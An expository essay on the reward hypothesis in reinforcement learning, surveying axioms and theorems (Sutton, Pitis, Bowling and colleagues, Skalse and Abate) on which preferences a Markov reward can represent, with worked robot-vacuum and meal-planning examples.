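# Which Preferences a Markov Reward Function Can and Cannot Represent

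## The reward hypothesis and what it means to represent a preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the system receives after each action, and training adjusts the system to increase the running total. The designer has to express everything they want from the system through those numbers, whether that is winning at chess or driving across town without hitting anyone. The reward hypothesis is the claim that for every goal, there is some reward such that maximizing it is the same as pursuing the goal.

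Over the past several years, computer scientists have tried to work out when the reward hypothesis is true. Their answers differ, in large part because they start from different definitions of a goal and different standards for how closely a reward must match a goal to represent it.

### A robot vacuum with two states

A simple example is a robot vacuum that is always in one of two *states*, on its dock or on the floor. In either state it has two *actions*, stay and move. Moving takes it to the other place, staying on the floor means cleaning, and staying on the dock does nothing. The states, the actions and the probabilities of getting from one state to the next make up the *environment*. Here every move succeeds, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1.

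A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its choices may depend on the past or be random. A *stationary* policy ignores the past, and a *deterministic* one never randomizes. The vacuum has four policies that are both stationary and deterministic. Two of them never leave the dock and differ only in what they would do on the floor, so these policies produce three different runs from the dock. The vacuum can settle on the floor (move out once, then clean forever), sit on the dock, or shuttle back and forth without cleaning. The sequence of states and actions in a run is its *trajectory*.

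A *Markov reward function* assigns a number to the latest state and action, whatever happened before. Suppose the owner sets −1 for moving off the dock, because the flap in front of it wears out, 3 for each step of cleaning, and 0 for everything else. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

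With γ = 1/2, which is far lower than usual but makes the sums easy, settling on the floor returns −1 + 3(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2. Sitting on the dock returns 0. Shuttling gives a reward of −1 on every other step and returns −(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = −4/3. An environment with a reward and a discount factor is a *Markov decision process*.

Suppose the flap jams half the time and the vacuum receives a reward of −1 on every attempt. Settling on the floor is then a single policy with many possible trajectories. Half the runs return 2 as before, a quarter need two attempts and return 0, an eighth need three and return −1, and so on. Reinforcement learning ranks policies by *expected return*, the average return weighted by probability, which is 2/3 for this policy.

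### Sutton's sentence

Richard Sutton, one of the computer scientists who built the field, holds that pursuing a goal amounts to maximizing the expected value of a cumulative sum of scalar rewards. He applies this to "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", which he says can be "well thought of" in this way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) credits this statement to Sutton in 2004 and also cites Michael Littman, who lectured on it in 2017. The slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) give the same names and dates.

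In the reward hypothesis, *scalar* means that the reward is a single number, so speed and safety cannot be scored separately. *Expected value* means that policies are judged by their average result over chance outcomes, so two policies with the same average count as equally good even if one is much riskier. *Cumulative sum* means that each step contributes its own reward and these rewards are added together. "Well thought of" is vague, and much of the later mathematics consists of attempts to define it.

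The reward hypothesis does not include the word *Markov*. Theorists add it because a reward that may depend on the entire past makes the hypothesis much easier to satisfy and much less useful. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, defend the restriction by noting that economists, psychologists and biologists already think of reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and that Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning. They also doubt that a learner could handle rewards that depend on history, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. For the vacuum, a Markov reward is a list of four numbers, while a reward that could depend on the whole of a ten-step run from the dock would need a separate number for each of 1,024 runs.

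Bowling and colleagues argue that the hypothesis matters because of its connection to a definition by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If this definition is right, and every goal amounts to maximizing a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would also solve AI.

The reward hypothesis is easy to confuse with a later claim that has a similar name. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that the generic objective of maximizing reward would drive behaviour that exhibits most if not all of the abilities that intelligence involves, such as perception and language. Language, for example, would not need its own goal of parsing sentences. This hypothesis is about what a reward maximizer would become able to do, whereas Sutton's 2004 sentence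 is about which goals a reward can express. Either could be true without the other. A simple reward in a rich enough world might produce great intelligence even if some human goals correspond to no reward, and every goal might correspond to a reward even if pursuing those goals made no learner intelligent. The theorems about what rewards can represent therefore bear on the 2004 sentence and largely leave the 2021 hypothesis open.

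### What the designer wants and the signal that conveys it

To test Sutton's hypothesis, we have to describe goals without mentioning reward. If "the task" just means "the reward function", then every task has a reward function and the hypothesis is true by definition.

Abel and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate the task from the signal that conveys it. Alice is a designer with a task in mind, and Bob is a learner who maximizes whatever reward he receives. Abel and colleagues propose treating reward as an answer only to which signal would convey any such task to Bob, not to what a task is for Alice. Alice may know every detail of the environment and think about her task in terms that Bob could never represent, but he receives only one number per step. The question about Sutton's hypothesis then becomes whether, for each thing Alice might want, there is a reward function that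 conveys it to Bob.

In practice, engineers also use rewards to help a learner find good behaviour sooner, often by adding small ones along the way. Abel and colleagues ask whether the rewards represent the task correctly, and postpone the question of whether Bob would learn quickly from them.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the distinction in terms borrowed from linguistics. They argue that a reward of 7, like a string of letters, has no meaning on its own. On their account, rewards are syntax, and their meaning is the preference over behaviour that they refer to. Doubling all of the vacuum's rewards, to −2, 6 and 0, doubles every return and leaves every comparison between policies unchanged, so on this view the two reward functions mean the same thing. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves these comparisons, because it changes every policy's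 return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ).

### How much of the preference must come out right

If a reward's meaning lies in the comparisons it yields, we still have to decide which comparisons count. Three standards are in use.

The most lenient asks only that the policy Alice wants be *optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. Almost anything passes. Let π be any stationary deterministic policy, write π(s) for the action it takes in state s, and set

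R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The reward on each step is at most 1, so no policy can have a return above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Following π gives a reward of 1 on every step, whatever the environment does, so π attains this maximum and is optimal. Any other optimal policy differs from π only in states it never visits, because a policy that might depart from π in a state it visits would sometimes get a reward of 0 there, which lowers its expected return.

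Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general version in an appendix. Suppose each state has a non-empty set of permitted actions, and the reward is 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. (Adding 1 gives the 1 and 0 above.) The optimal policies are then those that never take a forbidden action. They also prove the converse: for any Markov reward, there is a set of permitted actions in each state such that the optimal policies are exactly those that take only permitted actions. This is why the simple proof needs a deterministic policy. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can never be the *only* optimal policy, because if it is optimal, all three actions are permitted, and playing rock every time is optimal too.

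Skalse and Abate call the question of representation under this standard "rather trivial", which seems right. The construction works only because Alice has already written down the right action for every state, which leaves Bob little to learn. Bowling and colleagues object similarly to identifying goals with behaviour in general, because it reduces the agent's computation to carrying out a policy that the goal already specifies.

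A more practical worry is that two rewards can make the same policy best but rank the failures differently. Suppose the vacuum's flap never jams, and apply the 1-and-0 reward with settling on the floor as the wanted policy. Settling returns 2 and sitting on the dock returns 0, as under the owner's own reward, but shuttling returns 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 instead of −4/3, so sitting on the dock replaces shuttling as the worse failure. Abel and colleagues make the point with a standard textbook example, a grid of four squares by three with a goal in one square and a fire in another. Describing the task as reaching the goal as quickly as possible doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that harmlessly stands at the start forever.

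The first remedy is to let Alice specify a *set of acceptable policies*, which divides the deterministic policies into good and bad. A reward represents the set if every good policy has a higher return than every bad one. The strict version also requires the good policies to have equal returns, while the looser version lets them differ. Suppose the vacuum's owner accepts settling or sitting but not shuttling. The original reward passes the looser test because settling returns 2 and sitting returns 0, both above the −4/3 for shuttling. Raising the penalty for leaving the dock from 1 to 3 makes it pass the strict test too, with returns of 0, 0 and −4. Some sets cannot be represented by any Markov reward.

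The most demanding standard is that the reward reproduce Alice's whole *policy ordering*, meaning that she ranks one policy below another exactly when the first has a lower expected return. This standard includes the strict version of the previous test, since a set of acceptable policies is an ordering with two tiers. Skalse and Abate adopt it for most of their results because training rarely reaches the optimum. In robotics, for example, finding the globally best policy is typically infeasible. The policy where training stops depends on a long series of comparisons between mediocre policies and slightly better ones. Under the 1-and-0 reward, a vacuum that has learned to leave the dock but not to stay on the floor scores two thirds of the maximum, even though its owner considers this the worst possible behavior.

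This is a good reason to require more than a correct optimum, but it is less clear that it justifies requiring the complete ordering. Strictly, the reward only has to be right about the policies that training might produce, which may be a small fraction of all policies. Skalse and Abate argue that only the full ordering gives a robust guarantee, which is reasonable because nobody can list in advance the policies that training is likely to produce. But a reward can fail this test by misranking two terrible policies that nobody would ever deploy. A proof that no reward reproduces a certain ordering therefore shows a less serious limitation than a proof that no reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones.

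### Preferences over policies, trajectories and lotteries

So far Alice has compared policies, but she could instead compare the trajectories they produce. Abel and colleagues also consider orderings of fixed-length trajectories, where a reward function has to give the better trajectory the higher return. Alice can then ask for the goal to be reached safely within thirty steps or, failing that, for a subgoal to be reached within twenty, without having to compare policies.

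Bowling and colleagues go further and define preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. Their trajectories consist of observations and actions, and their definition of a goal does not refer to the environment. The environment matters only when comparing policies. Together, a policy and an environment determine a lottery over the first n steps, and one policy is at least as good as another if, from some n onwards, its lottery is always at least as good. The same preference can therefore apply in different environments, and the agent still has to work out which policy best satisfies it.

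The vacuum example shows what lotteries add to a ranking of sure outcomes. Compare the owner's reward, which subtracts 1 for leaving the dock, with one that subtracts 2. When the flap always opens, the second reward gives returns of 1 for settling, 0 for sitting and −8/3 for shuttling, so both rewards rank the three trajectories the same way. If the flap jams half the time, trying to settle has an expected return of 2/3 under the first reward and −2/3 under the second, so it is better than sitting under the first and worse under the second. The ranking of the three sure outcomes does not determine *how much* better one is than another, and those differences can change which option is best when outcomes are uncertain.

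Ranking lotteries also requires more of Alice, because she has to rank all of them, including those that no available policy could produce. For example, no stationary policy of the vacuum yields an even chance between settling on the floor at once and sitting on the dock for ever, because a policy with any chance of leaving the dock on a given step will eventually leave it. An ordering of stationary policies therefore doesn't have to include that lottery. Skalse and Abate give this gap as one reason why results from decision theory, which usually assumes preferences over all lotteries, only sometimes apply to reinforcement learning.

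The choice varies even among papers that sound alike. Abel and colleagues order deterministic policies and allow the ordering to be partial, while Skalse and Abate order all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, and require every pair to be compared. Bowling and colleagues consider preferences over lotteries and give five axioms that are together necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to exist, provided the discount factor may vary from step to step.

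## The axioms a preference must satisfy to have a Markov reward

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced four of these five axioms in the 1940s to describe a person who chooses consistently between gambles. The fifth concerns time. It is needed because rewards arrive one step at a time, and a preference can satisfy the other four axioms even if no Markov reward represents it.

### Four axioms about gambles

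The axioms apply to preferences over lotteries. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. The axiom permits indifference, so someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it. Someone torn between a well-paid job abroad and a modest one near their parents may violate it. If they were indifferent, a small rise in the foreign salary would settle the choice, but they may well stay just as torn. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without this axiom.

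*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pie and pie to soup violates it. No scores for the three dishes could match these preferences, because soup would have to score higher than itself.

*Independence* requires that A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that have the same chance of heads and both give chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives an apple and the other a banana. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer to flip the apple coin, however likely heads is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already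 landed but nobody has looked. If it landed tails, the choice of coin made no difference, and if it landed heads, the apple coin is better.

*Continuity* requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. Suppose a commuter prefers the coffee across the road to the coffee on their own side, and prefers either to being hit by a car. Continuity implies that the commuter prefers to cross if the chance of an accident is small enough. Someone who would accept no risk of an accident for better coffee violates the axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that without Continuity, a preference may need a reward that is a list of numbers in order of priority.

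Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if it has a *utility function* u with two properties: A is at least as good as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which we can choose freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

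To build u, we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Continuity implies that every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and we set the outcome's utility to the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, so every lottery reduces to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome.

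### A reward that depends on the whole past

If the outcomes are trajectories, each finite trajectory h has a utility u(h). We can choose the zero point so that the empty trajectory, in which nothing has happened yet, has utility 0. Now let the reward for a step t that follows h be the change in utility that t brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the trajectory h followed by t. When we sum these rewards along a run, every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so only the utility of the whole trajectory remains. As Bowling and colleagues point out, the reward hypothesis is then trivially true for any preference that satisfies the four axioms.

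However, the reward depends on h. Suppose the vacuum's owner wants exactly one step of cleaning, and assigns a utility of 0 to a run with no cleaning, 3 to a run with one step, and 1 to a run with more. The first step of cleaning then earns 3, the second −2, and later ones 0, although the vacuum is in the same state and takes the same action each time. A Markov reward must be the same for all of these steps.

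### Axioms about time and the case against a fixed discount

To get a Markov reward, we have to restrict how a preference between futures may depend on the past. Economists had already done this for streams of income and consumption. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Tjalling Koopmans with the first derivation of discounted, additive utility from axioms, in 1960. One of Koopmans's conditions, *stationarity*, is that if two streams start the same way, changing that shared start doesn't change which stream is better. Many people violate it. They prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days have passed, they prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day.

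Koopmans's framework left out chance. In 1975, Matthew Sobel derived results about policies directly from preferences. He proved, for example, that repeated improvements lead to better policies, and that if an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is optimal. To handle infinite runs, he assumed *countable transitivity*, which extends Transitivity from a finite chain of comparisons to an infinite one.

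Pitis combined these ideas with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His preferences are over *prospects*, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. He avoids bare trajectories because they leave out the risks a policy ran. A trajectory that narrowly missed a dangerous region doesn't show what the agent would have done inside it. He assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on earlier events, and adds three axioms to the four about gambles:

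- Two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there, whatever they would have done elsewhere.
- An agent that has decided on its next action ranks plans for afterwards in the same order before and after taking that action. Pitis calls this *dynamic consistency*.
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another comes ever closer in utility to following the first policy for ever, as n grows. He calls this *horizon continuity*.

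He uses these to derive a reward R(s, a) and a positive multiplier Γ(s, a) for each state and action. The utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy is R(s, a) plus Γ(s, a) times the expected utility of following the policy from the next state. This is the usual formula for a discounted return, except that the discount factor can vary with the state and action.

Pitis uses a walk along a cliff to show that the variation matters. Three parallel paths run along the cliff forever, and at each step the walker can stay on the same path or drop one level, but never climb. The middle column of the table gives the utilities he assigns. The right-hand column gives the returns if we set γ = 0.9 and choose rewards to match the first five walks.

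| Walk | Assigned utility | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, drop at once, then stay low | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, wait one step, then drop | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, drop twice in a row | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, wait one step, then drop twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

No other fixed discount helps. A step on the middle path followed by a future worth 80 is worth 70 in total, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. Dividing each reward by 1 − γ gives the return from staying on that path forever. For every γ below 1, this return is exactly 10 higher on the middle path, whereas the assigned utility is 50 higher on the high path.

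A variable discount removes the conflict. Each step along the high path could earn 25 and halve the value of everything after it, while each step along the middle path could earn 0 and multiply the value of everything after it by 0.875. Staying high forever is then worth 25/(1 − 1/2) = 50, waiting one step there is worth 25 + 70/2 = 60, and the values for the middle path are also consistent.

Pitis also proves that for any preference that satisfies his axioms and has an optimal policy, and for any fixed γ below 1, some reward makes that policy optimal with the correct utility. The cliff example is therefore a problem only if the reward must also rank the bad walks correctly. The proof in that example also assumes that the reward can depend only on which path the walker is on, not on how long they have been there. Still, few people would call the assigned utilities irrational. A strictly constant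 discount is also less common in practice than it sounds. For example, Bowling and colleagues note that the discount effectively drops to 0 when a game ends.

Pitis even allows multipliers above 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. Suppose the walker who tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and then drops to the low path. With a multiplier of 1.2 on the high path, this plan's utility U satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(U/2 + 80/2), so U = 182.5. A walker who never slipped would build up an infinite return, but the chance of this is zero. Earlier economists had ruled out such multipliers by requiring a bounded utility for every conceivable trajectory. Pitis replies that an agent needs no opinion about trajectories that can't happen, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move forever.

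### Memorylessness and Additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh returned to trajectories and found that one extra axiom gives almost the same formula. Their axiom, *Memorylessness*, is that for any trajectory τ and any two lotteries L and M that start where τ ends, τ·L is at least as good as τ·M exactly when L is at least as good as M. Suppose a traveller reaches a junction by one of two routes and then chooses between two towns. The four axioms about gambles allow the traveller's preference between the towns to depend on the route taken, but Memorylessness does not.

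The derivation uses the fact that a utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Put the same step t in front of every lottery that could follow it. By Memorylessness, their order doesn't change, so the utilities with t in front and the utilities without it represent the same preference. They can therefore differ only by a shift, r(t), and a positive stretch, m(t):

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

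Two numbers for each possible step are now enough, where before we needed a separate number for every trajectory.

To get a plain sum of rewards, with m(t) = 1 everywhere, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *Additivity*. Suppose two gambles each have a branch that begins with the same trajectory and has the same probability. Under Additivity, replacing that trajectory with another in both gambles must not change which gamble is better, even if their other branches differ. For example, if our traveller prefers the scenic route to the motorway, and the seaside town to the market town, Additivity implies that the scenic route to the seaside is at least as good as the motorway to the market. Memorylessness does not guarantee this, because the scenic route may be so tiring that nothing after it gives much pleasure. If the scenic route has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1,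 the motorway has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1, and the seaside and market towns are worth 10 and 9, then the scenic trip to the seaside is worth 3 and the motorway trip to the market is worth 10.

A plain sum can imitate a fixed discount if every run has a constant chance of ending at each step. A multiplier that varies with the step is harder to fit into Sutton's phrase "cumulative sum". Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that rewards alone may be inadequate for memoryless preferences, because the multipliers are a second signal. Bowling and colleagues count a variable discount as part of the cumulative sum, so they reach a more favourable result from nearly the same mathematics.

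Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also study an even stronger axiom for tasks where only the result matters, as in chess. Under this axiom, each state has a number, and a trajectory's utility is the number of its last state minus the number of its first.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

The theorem by Bowling and colleagues depends on four assumptions about what Sutton's sentence means, the first two of which are already familiar:

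1. A goal is a preference over lotteries on finite trajectories.
2. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good from some point on.
3. Maximizing a cumulative sum means ranking policies in the same eventual way by their expected n-step return, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, where each γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the observation and action in step t.
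4. "Well thought of" means that for any such goal, some r and γ rank policies exactly as the goal does.

The variable discount γ covers the usual kinds of return. A constant γ below 1 gives the discounted return, γ = 1 gives a total or average reward, and γ = 0 marks the end of an episode.

Their fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-indifference*, requires that for every step t and all lotteries A and B, the following two gambles are equally good:

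- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, both gambles are fair coin flips. For example, a coin might decide whether you get a holiday or an evening at home, with an hour in traffic before one of the two. The axiom requires you not to care whether the traffic comes before the holiday or before the evening at home.

For smaller values of γ(t), utilities make the axiom easier to understand. Setting the utilities of the two gambles equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). If A and B have different utilities, we can rearrange this as

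[u(t·A) − u(t·B)] / [u(A) − u(B)] = γ(t)

A and B don't appear on the right-hand side, so the ratio must be the same for every pair of futures. A step may shrink the differences between the futures that follow it, but it must shrink them all in the same proportion. If an hour in traffic halves the difference between a holiday and an evening at home, it must also halve the difference between an evening at home and a trip to the dentist.

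The rest of the proof is short. Let B be the empty trajectory, which has utility 0, and define r(t) as the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for any trajectory h. Conversely, if utilities have this form, r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A), and the axiom holds. The *Markov Reward Theorem* is that a preference over lotteries satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function of this form. The discount γ is the function in the fifth axiom, and r is unique except for its scale.

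We can therefore double every reward, but we can't add a constant to them all. As we saw earlier, adding a constant doesn't change any comparison between policies in endless runs with a fixed discount, because every policy collects the constant equally often. But here we also compare trajectories of different lengths, and adding 3 to every reward could turn a step that is worse than doing nothing into one that is better.

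Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to Memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, and to Additivity if γ(t) is always 1. The first equivalence needs a small correction when γ(t) = 0, because all futures after t are then equally good, whereas Memorylessness requires them to keep their order. The proof assumes a positive γ(t) at this point. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses a looser version of Memorylessness in which a step may either preserve the order of all futures or make them all equally good.

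### Recovering the reward from a preference

The theorem also shows how to calculate the reward. Suppose a second owner of a robot vacuum has a preference that satisfies the axioms but has never written down a reward. We consider two steps, cleaning (c) and moving off the dock (m). For each trajectory, we ask the owner for the probability p that would make them indifferent between getting that trajectory for certain and a gamble that gives the best trajectory in the table with probability p and the worst one otherwise.

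| Trajectory | Break-even p | Utility, 10p − 2 |
|---|---|---|
| c·c (clean twice) | 1 | 8 |
| c (clean once) | 0.7 | 5 |
| m·c (move, then clean) | 0.4 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0 |
| m (move) | 0 | −2 |

The formula 10p − 2 gives doing nothing a utility of 0, as the theorem requires, and the factor of 10 is an arbitrary choice of unit. The rewards are the utilities of the single steps, so r(c) = 5 and r(m) = −2. The discount for a step is the utility that cleaning adds after it, divided by the utility of cleaning on its own. After one step of cleaning, a second adds 8 − 5 = 3, so γ(c) = 3/5 = 0.6. After moving off the dock, cleaning adds 2 − (−2) = 4, so γ(m) = 4/5 = 0.8.

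Under a Markov reward, these four numbers fix the utility of every other trajectory made up of the two steps. Moving off the dock and then cleaning twice must be worth −2 + 0.8 × 8 = 4.4, which means a break-even probability of 0.64. If the owner answers 0.5 instead, the utility is 3, and the second cleaning adds only 1 after the move, compared with 3 without it. The ratio is then 1/3, not the 0.8 in the table. The owner still has a utility function, but no Markov reward represents it.

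Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that does the same for all possible steps. It sorts the one-step trajectories together with those that repeat a single step twice, finds the break-even probabilities by repeated comparisons, and calculates γ(t) as u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. The amount of sorting grows slightly faster than the number of steps. The formula divides by zero for any step with a reward of 0, but the second step can be replaced with a different one that has a non-zero reward. The algorithm assumes the five axioms hold and doesn't test them.

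### Endless runs

The utilities in these theorems apply to finite trajectories, but a robot vacuum may run forever. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless run as the limit of the utilities of its first n steps, and assume that this limit exists when they compare policies. Pitis's horizon continuity has a similar purpose. Bowling and colleagues avoid limits by asking only which policy stays ahead after some point.

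Their rule works well for average reward. If one policy earns 2 per step on average and another earns 1, both totals may be infinite, but the first is eventually ahead and stays ahead. In other cases, the rule can't compare two policies even though the underlying preference over lotteries is complete. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while another earns 1/2 once and then nothing. The first policy's total alternates between 1 and 0, while the second's remains at 1/2, so neither stays ahead.

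The rule also ranks some policies above others with the same expected return. With γ = 1/2, a policy that earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards has a return of 1, and so does a policy that earns 1/2 on every step. But the second policy's running discounted total is 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and never reaches 1, so the first policy ranks strictly higher. David Abel, who co-authored the theorem, has since acknowledged with Ho that the rule is "just one choice" among the ways to compare policies.

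### The designer's version

So far, the theorem has assumed that the agent holding the preference also receives the reward. Usually a designer holds the preference and a separate agent receives the reward, as with Alice and Bob in the earlier thought experiment. Bowling and colleagues adapt the theorem to this case by defining the preference over the designer's observations, which may include more than the agent sees. The five axioms then apply to those observations.

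The designer could send the agent both a reward and a discount at every step, but reinforcement learning normally allows only one number. Bowling and colleagues therefore have the designer multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it. With the numbers recovered above, the vacuum receives 5 for cleaning on its first step, 4 for cleaning straight after moving off the dock, and 3 for cleaning a second time. The designer's reward function is still Markov, but the number the agent receives depends on the past.

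The designer's observations can also include a record of earlier events. For example, a record of whether the vacuum has already cleaned would let the owner who wants exactly one step of cleaning use a Markov reward. Allowing such records makes the theorem apply much more widely, but whether a preference satisfies the fifth axiom then depends on how the designer describes each step.

### Why some authors say "settled" and others say "false"

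Skalse and Abate (2022), in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should avoid risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They prove that many of these tasks, though natural and easy to describe, cannot be expressed by any scalar Markov reward. They take these counterexamples to disprove the hypothesis.

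Bowling and colleagues claim less than their title might imply. They explain in their slides that they settle the hypothesis by specifying "the implicit requirements on goals" for it to hold, and in their paper they explicitly decline to call it simply true or false. Their theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's impossibility proofs.

Sutton's sentence is about *all* goals, and the fourth assumption covers any preference over lotteries, so one counterexample is enough. If we hold the description of each step fixed, the owner who wants exactly one step of cleaning is a counterexample. After the first step, this owner prefers stopping to cleaning again. Under a Markov reward, the owner would then also have to prefer stopping at the outset to cleaning once, but this owner prefers cleaning once.

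A defender of the claim about Markov rewards could plausibly say that a preference which violates Transitivity isn't really a goal, because it's hard to see what someone with circular preferences is trying to achieve. There are also serious arguments for Independence, such as the one about the coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. This defense is weaker for the fifth axiom, because wanting the floor cleaned exactly once violates only that axiom and is neither confused nor irrational. If "all of what we mean by goals" includes such ordinary wishes, the claim is better described as false, and the five axioms describe which preferences it fails for.

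A preference that violates an axiom can still have a Markov reward that works in some environments. The "only if" half of the theorem is about preferences over lotteries, and a preference might violate an axiom only on lotteries that no available policy can produce. In an environment with a single action, for instance, every policy is the same, so any reward ranks them correctly. To prove that no reward works in a given environment, we need policies whose ranking reveals the violation.

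### Whether anyone's goals satisfy the axioms

A representation theorem establishes what follows if a preference satisfies the axioms, but not whether anyone has such a preference. Psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices violate the axioms about gambles. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from how they pursue them, so irrational choices need not mean irrational goals. That distinction is reasonable, but they acknowledge that their result assumes goals can be rationally expressed.

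Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that the theorem settles the hypothesis given its axioms, but question whether living things satisfy them. They argue that evolution violates Completeness because it produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that can't be ranked on a single scale. They also argue that an animal's drives can violate Independence because the body has to stay within limits as well as maximize quantities. Their Completeness argument seems weak when applied to agents, since a particular grasshopper could have a complete preference over its own futures even if nothing ranks grasshoppers against grass.

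Asking people about their preferences can more easily refute the axioms than confirm them. One careful answer of 0.5 where the theorem predicts 0.64 rules out a Markov reward for the vacuum's second owner. But the axioms cover infinitely many lotteries, most of which nobody will ever face, so no finite list of answers can show that they all hold. Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way for people to express preferences over his prospects. An agent only chooses between prospects that begin in its current state, but his axioms also require it to compare prospects that begin in different states.

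## Orderings of policies and trajectories that no Markov reward reproduces

A violated axiom doesn't prove that rewards fail in a particular environment. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the environment first: a finite set of states and actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting state. A task is then a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of the deterministic policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward *realizes* the task if the returns from the starting state obey every comparison in the task.

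"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves in Theorem 4.1, its main result, that for each of the three kinds of task "there exist (E, T) pairs for which no Markov reward function realizes T" in E, where E is an environment and T is a task. One example of each kind is enough to prove this, and all three examples can use the same small environment.

### Two meals and two dishes

Suppose a robot cooks lunch and dinner every day and can make either soup or pasta for each. The family will eat the two dishes in either order but won't eat the same dish twice in a day. The environment has two states, lunch and dinner, which alternate regardless of what the robot cooks. The robot has four stationary deterministic policies: SP (soup for lunch, pasta for dinner), PS, SS and PP. Only SP and PS are acceptable.

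Every policy passes through lunch and dinner equally often, so its return is a weighted sum of two rewards. If runs start at lunch, the lunch reward has weight L = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … and the dinner reward has weight D = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. For example,

V(SP) = L·R(lunch, soup) + D·R(dinner, pasta)

When we add the returns of the two acceptable policies, each of the four possible rewards appears once, with its usual weight. The same happens when we add the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore

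V(SP) + V(PS) = V(SS) + V(PP)

If SP and PS each had a higher return than both SS and PP, the left-hand side would be larger than the right-hand side. So no Markov reward represents what the family wants, even if SP and PS are allowed to have different returns.

This is a concrete version of Abel and colleagues' two-state example, in which the agent must take a different action in each state. The acceptable set is also a policy ordering with two tiers, and the same reasoning applies to two-step trajectories that each cover one day's menu, so the example proves the theorem for all three kinds of task.

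The family can still get one of its two acceptable menus by giving up the other. With γ = 1/2, the weights are L = 4/3 for lunch and D = 2/3 for dinner. If the robot receives 1 for soup at lunch, 1 for pasta at dinner and 0 otherwise, SP has a return of 2, SS 4/3, PP 2/3 and PS 0. The best policy, SP, is acceptable, but PS, which the family likes just as much, ranks below both menus they refuse. A robot that started with PS could raise its return by making soup twice a day, so training that stopped early could leave the family worse off.

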